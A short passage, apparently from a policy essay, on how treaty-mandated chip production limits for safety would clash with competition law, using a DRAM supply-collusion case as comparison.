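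Production limits are harder to reconcile with competition policy. In the current DRAM case, buyers accuse three companies of agreeing to hold back supply. A treaty could require chip suppliers to do the same under government supervision. Competition law would have to exempt them, and officials would need enough cost and output data to distinguish limits set for safety from collusion to raise prices.
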